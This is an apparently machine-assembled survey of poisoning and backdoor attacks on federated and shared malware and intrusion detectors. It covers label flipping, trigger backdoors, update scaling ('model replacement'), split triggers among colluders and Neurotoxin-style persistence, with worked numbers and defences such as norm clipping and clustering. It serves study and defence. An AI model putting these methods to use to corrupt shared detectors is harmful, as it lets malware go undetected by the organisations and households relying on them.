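# Poisoning and Byzantine participants in federated and shared security models

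## What is a shared detector, and who could corrupt it?

Malware detectors classify programs as harmful or harmless, and intrusion detectors identify attacks in network activity. Many of both now use machine learning. A training procedure fits a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to a large set of examples, and the model then classifies programs or traffic it was not trained on. A detector is shared if its examples, labels or parameters come from several organisations or households.

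Security teams share what they learn because no single network meets every threat, and because attackers keep changing their malware, so a detector becomes outdated without fresh examples. But raw data are hard to share. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, point to privacy law and to the harm an organisation may suffer if its security incident records leak. Sharing can still improve detection substantially. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, built a joint detector of malicious web traffic that scored about three times as high as a member's own model on one kind of data-stealing malware. However, everyone who contributes to such a detector could also damage it.

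### What a detector learns

A classifier learns from examples labeled good or bad. The detector that Ongun and colleagues built is a classifier. It turns each entry in a web log into 5,862 numbers, which describe such things as the address, the browser and the size of the reply, and learns which combinations go with the label "malicious". Most traffic on a real network has no labels, so somebody has to supply them.

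An anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour and raises an alarm at whatever does not fit. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, studies DÏoT, an anomaly detector in which gateways in people's homes learn how each type of smart device normally communicates. Such a detector can catch an attack that nobody has labelled before, but it treats any traffic present during training as normal. An attacker may therefore only need to be active and unnoticed while the detector learns, whereas misleading a classifier usually requires getting a wrong label attached to something.

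### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is a way for many contributors to train one model jointly while their raw data stay at home. Each contributor is a site (or client): a company, a university network, a home gateway. A central server coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break into five steps:

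1. The server selects the sites that will take part.
2. It sends them the current joint model, known as the global model.
3. Each site trains that model further on its own data, which shifts the parameters a little. This shift is the site's update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by a formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly, and the next round starts from the result.

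The ordinary aggregation rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised for training on mobile phones. It is a weighted mean:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{d}\, W_i^t$$

Here $G_t$ is the global model after round $t$, as a list of parameters; $n$ is the number of sites taking part; $W_i^t$ is the model that site $i$ holds after training in that round; $d_i$ is the number of training examples at site $i$; and $d$ is the total number of examples at all $n$ sites. (In the original paper the letter $n$ stands for the examples and $K$ for the sites.) Since the weights $d_i/d$ add up to one, the same rule can be written in terms of updates. With $\Delta_i^t = W_i^t - G_{t-1}$ for the update of site $i$,

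$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{d}\, \Delta_i^t$$

The formula has two weaknesses. First, the server never sees the data, so unless it has some other check, it must trust each site's reported count $d_i$, which determines that site's weight. Second, a mean doesn't limit how much one member can influence the result. Suppose ten sites hold equal amounts of data, and nine send a change of +1 for some parameter while the tenth sends −100. The mean is −9.1, so the global model moves far in the wrong direction. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain mean to limit this influence. McMahan and colleagues list clients that send corrupted updates among the problems of a deployed system, but leave them outside the scope of the paper.

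### Three other ways to share

Security companies and researchers pool malware labels through multi-scanner services, which run many antivirus engines on the same file. The best known is VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services inspect it, and the results go to the submitter and to partner companies, which use them to improve their own systems. The verdicts often disagree. In the sample report in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of 60 partners consider a file harmful. A team that wants training labels from such a report has to choose how many engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. A detector trained on those labels then learns the engines' mistakes, including any that an attacker has provoked.

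Threat-intelligence feeds list indicators of compromise, which are traces that let others recognise an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and patterns in web links. A subscriber can block whatever matches an entry, or use the entries to label its own logs. Ongun and colleagues consider these feeds the state of the art in cooperation between defenders, but limited, because somebody must first detect the attack, and a small change to the attacker's servers makes the indicator stale. If an entry is false, every subscriber that blocks matches automatically will block something harmless.

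A collaborative intrusion detection network does not need a joint model or a central coordinator. Each member runs its own detector. When a member cannot judge an event, it sends a description to other members and asks for their assessment. It then combines the answers, and may give more weight to peers whose earlier answers proved right. In other networks, members pass alerts to one another as they arise. A dishonest peer can report an attack as harmless or a harmless event as an attack. This corrupts the receiving member's decision about that event, but does not change its detector's parameters unless it also trains on the alerts it receives.

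### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model through what it learns from. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker disguises the malware and leaves the model unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training data or labels. The simplest version is label flipping, which in this field mostly means marking malware as harmless. Sometimes the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives malware as an example, because attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform while antivirus signatures determine the labels.

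In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can submit any list of numbers of the right length, without training honestly or at all. Data poisoning also changes the update, but through training, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. A defence that could withstand every possible update would therefore withstand every possible corruption of the data. They conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful but knew of no formal proof. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe hybrid attacks, which corrupt the data and also either the training or the update. They observe that attackers mostly use pure model poisoning to wreck a model, and data or hybrid poisoning to plant a particular error.

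An untargeted attack degrades the detector's overall performance. A targeted attack changes its answers on a small set of inputs and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. A backdoor is a planted, targeted error that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works normally. NIST uses the word only for errors set off by a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds to both training examples and later inputs. Avent and colleagues use it for targeted attacks in general, including those without an added pattern. Work on intrusion detection tends to need this wider sense. For example, Nguyen and colleagues call it a backdoor when the model accepts traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over smart devices, as normal, even though the attacker adds no pattern to that traffic.

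### Byzantine participants and Sybils

A Byzantine participant is a member that may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with others. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper about computers that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the paper's analogy, generals who have surrounded a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Formally, a commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

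*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, predates the name "Byzantine". It showed that to tolerate $f$ faulty processors a system generally needs $3f + 1$ of them, or $2f + 1$ if they can sign their messages. Federated learning also assumes that some participants may behave arbitrarily, but it drops most of the original problem. A trusted server sends everyone the same model, so the participants don't have to reach agreement among themselves, and these thresholds do not carry over directly. The remaining problem is how the server can get a sound result from $n$ updates when $f$ of them may be arbitrary.

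Counting $f$ Byzantine members assumes that each member is a separate party. A Sybil is one of several false identities run by a single attacker. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a system cannot rule out Sybils without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Any defence that relies on an honest majority therefore also relies on admission control.

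### Where the attacker stands

How much an attacker can do depends on the position from which the attack starts. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous submitter of files | The engines' verdicts on the submitted files | Which files enter the pool, but not directly their labels |
| Infected device behind an honest gateway | The device's own traffic and perhaps the gateway's reaction | Part of the traffic from which the gateway learns |
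| Compromised site | The site's data and, in each round, the global model | The site's data and labels; with deeper access, its update |
| Hostile member | The same, and the federation's internal rules and procedures | Data, labels and update, for as long as it remains a member |
| Several colluding members | The data and updates of all of them together | Several updates at once, fitted to one another |

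An attacker can use an infected device to corrupt the detector without breaking into any site. In the attack that Nguyen and colleagues devised, the gateways are secure and follow the protocol. The attacker controls only cheap devices in the home, which mix some malicious traffic into their ordinary traffic, and the gateway trains on the mixture. The detector already running on the gateway may still detect the malicious traffic and exclude it, or the server may flag the resulting model as abnormal. The study assumes that the attacker fully knows how the system works and what its parameters are, which is far more than a hijacked camera would normally reveal.

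An attacker inside a compromised site can inspect the global model, because the server sends it to every participant, and can follow the effect of the attack from round to round. A hostile member has much the same technical powers as an intruder at an honest one, but it has more time because it has no security staff of its own to hide from. Colluding members can also compare what honest training produces at each of them and keep their false updates within that range, which a single member would have to guess.

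The table does not include the server. Whoever controls it has full control of the model, and Ongun et al. and Bi et al. both assume the server is honest.

### A few organisations or thousands of devices

A corrupt participant has far more influence in some federations than in others. According to Avent and colleagues, a federation of organisations ("cross-silo") typically has 2 to 100 members, each with a known identity, and most of them take part in every round. A federation of devices ("cross-device") may have up to ten billion members. Its server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for a round, cannot address any particular device, and will probably never select the same one twice. One corrupt organisation among ten equal members contributes a tenth of the average round after round, while an attacker would need to control about a hundred thousand of a million phones to have the same share.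 Home gateways can fall in between, because there may be very many of them but a vendor can identify each one and select it repeatedly.

Organisations are harder to enter and easier to hold to account. Bi and colleagues consider malicious members less likely in a federation of large corporations bound by contract. Their argument is persuasive about hostile members but much less so about compromised sites, because a contract does not keep an intruder out. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federations between organisations. They found that adoption remains limited and that trust between the parties is one of the barriers. Their interviewees came mostly from health care, finance and machine-learning research, so the finding applies to security federations only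 by analogy.

### Two measures of an attack

Experiments on targeted poisoning usually report main-task accuracy and attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. For a detector, this is the share of the attacker's chosen malware that it labels harmless. Since no detector catches everything, the attack success rate means little without the share of that malware the detector missed before the attack.

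NIST notes that monitoring standard performance metrics usually reveals untargeted attacks, because they degrade the model so much. A backdoor may barely change those metrics. Suppose a test set has 10,000 files, half of them malware, and a detector judges 99% of them correctly, including all 50 files from one malware family. If poisoning only makes the detector miss that family, the attack success rate is 100%, but accuracy falls only to 98.5%. A defender could easily attribute that drop to ordinary variation between training runs.

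Even this half point may not show up, depending on how the main task is defined. Nguyen and colleagues compute main-task accuracy as the share of normal traffic that the detector correctly accepts. This is a sensible measure of false alarms, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%.

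## How can one contributor teach a joint model to ignore a malware family?

When an attacker tries to make a joint detector miss one malware family, the server averages the attacker's update with those of the honest sites, which shrinks its effect, and honest training in later rounds may undo what remains. Wrong labels alone do little to overcome either problem, so attackers have developed stronger techniques.

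### Relabelling the family

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the site follows the training protocol but labels its samples of the family as benign. Training lowers the parameters that link the family's typical features to malware, and the site's update carries that change to the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this kind of planted error a semantic backdoor because it works on unmodified inputs. Their image classifier learned to classify cars with racing stripes as birds. A malware author would not need to alter the malware, so even copies already in circulation would pass as benign.

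Averaging cancels most of the effect of poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 10 of whom trained in each round. When one malicious participant poisoned only its data and took part in a single round, the joint model did not learn the backdoor. An attacker who relies on data alone has to take part often, and even then progress is slow.

A site can gain some influence by overstating its number of training examples. If 20 sites have the same number of examples and one reports ten times its true number, its weight in the average rises from 5% to about 34%.

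### Adding a trigger

The attacker can add a trigger pattern to training examples labelled benign, and later to the malware that should evade detection, instead of relabelling malware. The training examples can be harmless programs with correct labels, so the attack can work even where somebody else assigns the labels. Honest sites hold no malware with the trigger, so their data do not contradict the association between the trigger and the benign label. However, the attacker must modify every malware file that should evade detection, and older copies without the trigger remain detectable.

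A trigger that works for any malware also protects the attacker's competitors, and it makes the poisoned model easier to recognise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, therefore designed triggers for single families. Malware by one author tends to share characteristics, and these triggers are meant to work only in combination with those characteristics. Yang and colleagues tested ten families in a collection of 149,534 Android apps, with poisoned apps making up 0.1% of the training set. They measured the attack's success only on malware that the clean model had caught.

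The poisoned model let through between 74% and 98% of the chosen family's files when they carried the trigger, and more than 90% for six of the ten families. The triggers were less selective than intended. When they were added to other malware, the most selective trigger let through 9% of the files and the least selective let through 66%. Performance on files without a trigger hardly changed.

These results come from a centrally trained classifier and an attacker who knew its architecture and training data. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data to design the trigger, the success rate stayed at 95% for one of three families but fell to 75% and 49% for the other two. In a federation, the attacker's change to the model would also have to remain effective after being averaged with other participants' updates.

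Planting a backdoor in a detector of network attacks may take even fewer poisoned examples. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted effective backdoors in a classifier of network flows (statistical summaries of connections) by poisoning 0.001% of the training data, without visibly reducing performance on clean traffic. Triggers in timing features needed the least poisoned data, and triggers in packet rates needed considerably more. However, Spelter and colleagues altered the features directly, without checking whether real traffic could produce the altered values. In real traffic, for example, the total time between packets in one direction cannot exceed the duration of the whole flow.

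### Files must run and traffic must be valid

An attacker targeting an image classifier can use a coloured square as a trigger because the altered image is still valid, but arbitrary changes to a program may stop it from running. Yang and colleagues report that an attacker can directly modify only 35 of the 2,351 features in a widely used dataset of Windows programs, and only 17 of those without affecting other features.

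Attackers can work within these limits. Severi and Meyer (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, built a tool that puts a trigger into Windows programs without breaking them, and used similar methods for Android apps and PDF files. Yang and colleagues built their triggers from code taken from harmless apps. This code adds other features that can weaken the trigger. The attack still worked, though it became slightly easier to detect.

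Attackers face different limits when they poison network traffic data. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, assume that the attacker can insert connections but cannot change or remove existing ones. Packet lengths must stay within their bounds, and protocols must use plausible ports. The detectors in their study also summarise all of a computer's connections in each 30-second period, so the attacker has to find real connections that add up to the desired totals. Their attacks were still effective at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%. This is a hundred times the rate that Spelter and colleagues needed, but the studies used different data and models, so the constraints may explain only part of the gap.

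These rules constrain an outsider more than a hostile member. An outsider who submits files or sends traffic needs valid examples both for poisoning and for the later attack. A hostile member can write impossible values into its own training data, and needs a working file or valid traffic only when it uses the backdoor. Relabelling avoids the problem because it doesn't change the malware. The attack by Nguyen and colleagues also avoids it, because it uses real attack traffic.

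### Enlarging the update

A site that controls its own update can cancel the effect of averaging. Suppose the attacker at site $a$ has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the global model. The server will multiply the site's update by $d_a/d$, the site's share of the data, so the attacker multiplies it by the inverse beforehand:

$$\Delta_a^t = \frac{d}{d_a}\,(X - G_{t-1})$$

After averaging, the attacker's contribution is exactly $X - G_{t-1}$. If the honest updates are small or cancel one another, the new global model $G_t$ is approximately $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It works best late in training, when the global model has nearly converged. The attacker does not need the exact scaling factor, since a smaller one can still plant the backdoor even if it does not fully replace the model.

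In a simplified example, twenty sites hold equal amounts of data, and the detector treats one malware family as malicious if a single weight is positive and benign if it is negative. The weight is +2.0 and the attacker wants it at −1.0, a change of −3.0. If the attacker sends −3.0 and the 19 honest sites leave the weight unchanged, the average update is −0.15 and the weight falls only to +1.85. Sending twenty times as much, −60, makes the average −3.0 and moves the weight to −1.0 in one round.

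If the server caps every change at 3.0, the attacker can move the weight by at most 0.15 per round. The same goal then takes 20 rounds, provided that no honest site moves the weight back. Four colluding sites would need five rounds.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a single enlarged update to raise accuracy on a backdoor task to almost 100% immediately, without affecting the main task. In image classification over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants achieved the same backdoor accuracy as one who controlled 20% but poisoned only data. In word prediction with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy.

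The defence in the example, capping the size of updates, is called norm clipping. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that a cap somewhat above the usual size of honest updates largely stopped this attack.

### Splitting a trigger among colluders

In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), colluding sites each train on one piece of a trigger pattern, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern against the global model. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on images and on a table of loan records, whose separate features resemble a malware detector's input more closely than images do. The paper reported that the distributed attack was more effective than a single attacker with the whole trigger and lasted longer. On handwritten digits, the distributed attack's success rate 50 rounds later was 89%, against 21% for the single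 attacker.

That comparison changed both whether the trigger was split and the number of attackers, with four in the distributed attack and one in the other. Xie and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of malicious updates. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger. They then ran this comparison as part of 875 simulated training runs.

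Most of the advantage came from having more attackers. Adding them raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Splitting helped when the pieces lay in the corners of the image, but not in the compact arrangement of the original attack. The number of attackers matters because, as in the 20-site example, four attackers under a cap have four times the influence of one, whatever pattern they train on.

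Lian and colleagues also found that a single piece of the trigger often works alone. In models trained on separate pieces, the best piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. A defender who tests only for the full trigger could miss several smaller ones. All these runs used image patterns and ordinary averaging, so it remains open whether splitting the trigger helps with any arrangement of malware features.

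### Families that honest sites have never met

A backdoor is easier to plant, and lasts longer, if no honest site holds examples that contradict it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, used this principle to build the edge-case backdoor, which targets inputs that are rare but possible in the ordinary data. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. The standard image collection they used contains aeroplanes, but none from that airline. Across five tasks, attackers making up 0.5 to 1% of the participants could plant such backdoors.

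Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a model that small disguises can fool also admits a backdoor. The attacker can change one layer of parameters so that the chosen inputs get the wrong answer while all other examples keep theirs. If $W$ and $W'$ are that layer's parameters before and after, the required change is bounded by

$$\|W - W'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

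Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of disguise that would fool the clean model, and $m$ is the number of inputs the attacker wants misclassified. The number $\rho$ (a smallest singular value) is low when the layer represents some examples almost alike. A companion bound shows that this construction needs larger changes when the chosen inputs are closer to ordinary data, so it favours unusual targets. But the proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, and the Android classifier of Yang and colleagues had 1,024 units in its hidden layer and about 100,000 training files. The theorem suggests why rare inputs are vulnerable in detectors like this one, but it does not guarantee that a backdoor exists.

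A malware family can be just such a target. Consider a simple detector that adds up one weight for each feature present in a file and converts the sum into a probability $q$ that the file is malware. Let $y$ be 1 for malware and 0 for a benign file, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the file has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight $w_j$ in proportion to the slope of the error $\ell$ (here the usual logistic loss):

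$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = (q - y)\,x_j$$

If no file at a site has the feature, $x_j$ is always 0 and training on those files never changes the weight. A site with no samples of the family therefore cannot correct the weight of a feature found only in that family. The same is true of neural network parameters connected directly to the input, but not of deeper parameters that many features share. Malware data are often sparse in this way, and the average app in the Android collection had about 50 of the 10,000 features.

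Many families are also rare. Of the 400 families in that collection, 13 account for 80% of the malware, and the other 387 average fewer than eight files each. If 20 organisations divided such a collection, at least 18 would have no files from a two-file family, so they would depend on the joint model to recognise it.

In the 20-site example, a few honest sites that hold the family can limit the attacker's effect. Suppose the cap is 3.0 and the attacker sends −3.0 in every round. Each honest site that holds the family trains the weight back to +2.0 on its own data, so it sends $2.0 - w$, where $w$ is the current weight. With $h$ such sites, their updates cancel the attacker's at $w = 2.0 - 3.0/h$.

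| Honest sites that hold the family | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches −1.0 after 20 rounds |
| 1 | Falls below zero in round 22, then approaches −1.0 |
| 2 | Settles at +0.5, so the detector still catches the family |
| 5 | Settles at +1.4 |

Real sites would rarely correct the weight so completely, so the exact numbers only illustrate the pattern. Without a cap, even well-informed sites could not prevent the one-round attack, because they have nothing to correct while the weight is still at +2.0. They can only correct the weight after the attack has changed it.

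Experiments support this. Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest share grew, but it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the examples. In a study of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, Sun and colleagues let honest participants keep correct examples from the start. The attack became less effective once attackers made up less than 1% of participants, and it became harder as the attacker targeted more people's handwriting.

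Even when other sites lack the family, their training on related families can restore some of the altered parameters, because malware authors reuse code and techniques. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw something similar with images. A backdoor for green cars was weaker than one for cars in front of striped walls, and they suspected this was because green cars looked more like the honest participants' own pictures.

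### Making the backdoor last

Once the attacker stops, honest training tends to erase the backdoor. In the 20-site example, a single honest site with samples of the family would bring the weight from −1.0 back above zero in eight rounds. If no site had samples of the family and no other training changed the weight, it would stay at −1.0.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) exploits this difference. Most of the change in a typical round falls on a small share of the parameters. An attacker can identify these parameters from the previous round's change in the global model and put the backdoor into the others. Neurotoxin relies on parameters that honest sites seldom change much, rather than on rare inputs as an edge-case backdoor does, so it can also make backdoors for more common inputs last longer.

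Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested backdoors in language and image models, not malware detectors. In a word-prediction task, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker left, while the Neurotoxin version stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. The attacker had controlled one of the ten devices in each of at least 40 rounds before leaving, and the server capped the size of updates throughout.

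A backdoor's durability matters most in large federations of devices, where the attacker may get to contribute only once. In a federation of a few organisations, a compromised site can renew an ordinary backdoor as it fades. A technique like Neurotoxin would mainly help the attacker there after the other members had discovered and excluded the site, because the backdoor could remain in the model they continued to train.

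## What have experiments on federated intrusion detectors shown?

Many of the attacks described so far targeted image or text models, or detectors that a single party trained. Several studies have tested attacks on federated intrusion detectors by dividing recorded traffic among simulated sites. In two of them, an attacker who controlled a fifth of the sites could make the joint detector miss almost all of the chosen attacks.

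### Mirai traffic in an honest home

DÏoT keeps a separate model for each type of device, such as a camera or a weather station. Each model is a recurrent neural network that reads packets in order and learns which sequences are usual for that type. In the attack, infected devices mix Mirai traffic into the data from which an honest gateway learns what is normal.

The gateway's own detector and the server's checks on updates each limit how much attack traffic the devices can add. Nguyen and colleagues measured both limits with three datasets. Two contained normal traffic from 18 devices in a smart home and 28 in an office. The third came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 types of attack traffic, including scanning and flooding.

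To find the first limit, they added attack traffic to 7,688 windows of traffic from five types of device until the detector raised an alarm. On average, this happened when the ratio of attack traffic to benign traffic, which they call the poisoned data rate, reached 36.7% (±6.5 percentage points). The detector judges each window of 250 samples as a whole, so a sizeable minority of abnormal traffic can pass undetected.

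Nguyen and colleagues then simulated 100 gateways by dividing recordings of one type of weather station among them. With infected devices behind 20 gateways and a poisoned data rate of 35%, the attack success rate was 100%, and the joint model still accepted all normal traffic. The success rate could reach 100% at every tested share of affected gateways above 5%.

But a rate of 35% is close to the first limit, so some windows would probably have set off the alarm. The limit is lower still if the server compares updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested a filter that sorts updates into two clusters by their distances from one another and discards the smaller one. With 25 of 100 gateways affected, the filter removed the poisoned updates when the rate was 30%. At 20% it failed, and the attack success rate reached 100% after three rounds. They concluded that the attack could succeed and escape the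 filter at rates above 10% and up to 20%.

Capping updates at a size typical of honest gateways did not stop the attack either, even when the server also added random noise to the combined model. With the most noise, the attack success rate still reached 100% after four rounds at poisoned data rates of at least 20%. The cap does little because a gateway that trains normally on slightly contaminated data sends an update of roughly normal size. The noise did harm the detector, which then flagged 5.8% of normal traffic, a false alarm rate few households would accept.

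The attack on DÏoT needs a lot of poisoned data. With a quarter of the gateways affected and a poisoning rate of 20%, attack traffic amounted to 5% of the benign traffic across the federation. Severi, Boboila and colleagues needed only 0.1% for their trigger attacks on centrally trained classifiers. One likely reason is that a trigger attack only has to link one pattern to a label, while the attack on DÏoT has to make many kinds of malicious behaviour look normal.

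The simulation may also overstate how well the clustering filter would work in practice. The gateways shared recordings of the same type of device, so their honest updates should have resembled one another. Real households use their devices in different ways, so their honest updates would vary more and a poisoned one would stand out less.

### The share of sites an attacker needs

The number of sites, the number of attackers and the choice of trigger can all affect a backdoor. Merzouk (2024) varied them separately in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, which includes experiments first published in 2023 with three co-authors. The experiments used UNSW-NB15, a dataset of 82,332 traffic records from an emulated network, 55% of them attacks. Merzouk divided the records into 1,000 portions, one per site, and trained a small neural network for 100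 rounds with 10 to 500 sites. Malicious sites set a trigger feature to its highest value and labelled the altered records benign, but otherwise followed the training procedure and did not enlarge their updates. Merzouk ran every combination 100 times and averaged the results.

| Malicious share of sites | Attack success rate with 20 sites | Attack success rate with 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
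| 20% | 96.1% | 99.97% |
| 30% or more | Above 99% | Above 99% |

The attacker's share of participants mattered far more than the size of the federation, as one would expect when contributions are averaged. Recruiting honest members therefore helps only if the attacker cannot add identities at the same pace.

Federation size did affect how visible the attack was. With ten sites and no attacker, accuracy averaged 83.2% and varied by about 2.4 points between runs. One malicious site lowered it to about 81%, a drop that an operator watching a single run could easily mistake for chance. With 500 sites and no attacker, accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points. When 40% of those sites were malicious, it fell by 6.2 points, far more than chance would explain.

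The success rate also depended on the trigger, ranging from 17% to 99.99% across features with one malicious site among ten. The most effective trigger was a particular connection state, but setting that feature also let more than 64% of attacks past an unpoisoned detector, so much of the apparent success was ordinary evasion. Merzouk counted every triggered attack classified as benign, including those the clean detector would have missed. The rates in the table may be inflated in the same way.

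Using features such as the connection state, protocol or service as triggers has another drawback: changing them may stop the attack itself from working. Merzouk therefore used the rate at which the destination sends data as the trigger for the comparison in the table. An attacker without access to a strong feature can combine several weak ones. The success rate was 38% with a single weak feature and 99% with six.

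### What overall accuracy hides

Label flipping needs no trigger, and its effect depends on which labels the attacker changes. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three versions. Relabelling benign traffic as attacks aims to make the detector constantly raise false alarms, relabelling attacks as benign aims to stop it from ever raising an alarm, and reversing all labels aims to make it wrong about everything.

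The experiments used N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine commercial devices, recorded both when they were clean and when they were infected with Mirai or BASHLITE, two programs that take over smart devices. Eight sites each had the traffic of one device, and the ninth device was used to test how well the detector handled unfamiliar equipment. One, two or three of the sites were malicious, and either reversed all their labels or altered their updates directly.

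In one of the direct attacks, malicious sites reverse and enlarge their updates so that the global model moves backwards. If honest training would produce the same update everywhere, the malicious sites must multiply theirs by a negative factor $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(n-f)+\alpha f}{n} = -1$$

With $n = 8$ sites and $f = 1$ attacker, $\alpha$ is −15. If three attackers collude, each needs an $\alpha$ of only about −4.3, so their updates are less conspicuous. The reversal is approximate in practice because real sites have different data and produce different updates.

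Rey and colleagues found plain averaging highly vulnerable to several attacks, even with a single malicious site. More robust aggregation rules helped considerably, but not enough to make the federation secure. Leaving the federation, however, would mean more false alarms. Anomaly detectors that sites trained alone wrongly flagged about 40% of normal traffic from an unfamiliar device, compared with about 8% for jointly trained detectors.

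The tests with malicious sites used data that were 95% benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would be 95% accurate. On the original recordings, where attacks make up 92% of the data, the same detector would be 8% accurate. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) avoids this problem by also measuring recall, the share of a given class that the model recognises.

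Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, found that label flipping can significantly degrade a joint intrusion detector, especially when it targets particular classes. Their follow-up paper, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), found effects that ranged from severe to greatly reduced, depending on the dataset and on hyperparameters (training settings such as step size). It is therefore risky to generalise from an experiment with one dataset and one configuration.

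*Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) studied a federation in which intermediate servers combine updates before passing them on. Label flipping reduced accuracy by 10.53%, with most of the damage in the targeted classes. Tests of a defence in *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that the damage is concentrated there. The defence improved recall of the targeted class by up to 70%, but the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 1 to 14%.

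Attackers can also choose which labels to flip. The attack in *Adapt-LFA* uses the model's gradients, which indicate how each example affects training, to find the labels that increase errors most when flipped. The paper's test data include CICIoV2024, a collection of attacks on a vehicle. Accuracy fell by 10% for a recurrent network and 13% for a convolutional one.

*Backdoor attacks against federated learning-based IoT intrusion detection systems* (Pignati, 2025) reports that backdoors also work when the attacker has to follow the rules of network traffic. Pignati tested two kinds of backdoor on CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of network attacks, and on UNSW-NB15, with data divided both evenly and unevenly among the sites. The detectors were highly vulnerable, particularly to targeted attacks that used a second neural network to generate the poisoned data.

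### Joint detectors that vote

The results above come mostly from neural networks, whose parameters the server can average. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) instead tested a federated forest in *BRFID*. Each of three sites trained 100 decision trees, which classify traffic through a series of simple tests on its features. The server combined all 300 trees into one model that classifies traffic by majority vote.

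One experiment used the CICIDS2017 dataset and gave each site a different mix of attacks. One site then flipped a random share of its labels. On a common test set, the joint detector's performance hardly changed, while the malicious site's own model performed worse.

| Labels reversed at the malicious site | Accuracy of the joint detector | Accuracy of the malicious site's own model |
|---|---|---|
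| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The 200 honest trees can outvote the 100 poisoned ones only if enough of them agree. If all the malicious site's trees label a certain attack as benign, it will pass when just 51 of the 200 honest trees make the same mistake. If all 300 trees were honest, 151 would have to be wrong. An attack that almost every honest tree recognises will still be caught, but one that honest sites have rarely seen may get through. The experiment did not test this case, because the malicious site reversed labels at random and the sites shared 40% of every attack type.

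Label flipping did much more harm on the same dataset in *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023), where the joint model's accuracy was 84.3% under attack and 97.1% after the server filtered out suspicious sites. The two studies used different attack settings and models, so voting may explain only part of the difference. Muallem and colleagues expect plain averaging to be less robust and plan to test it.

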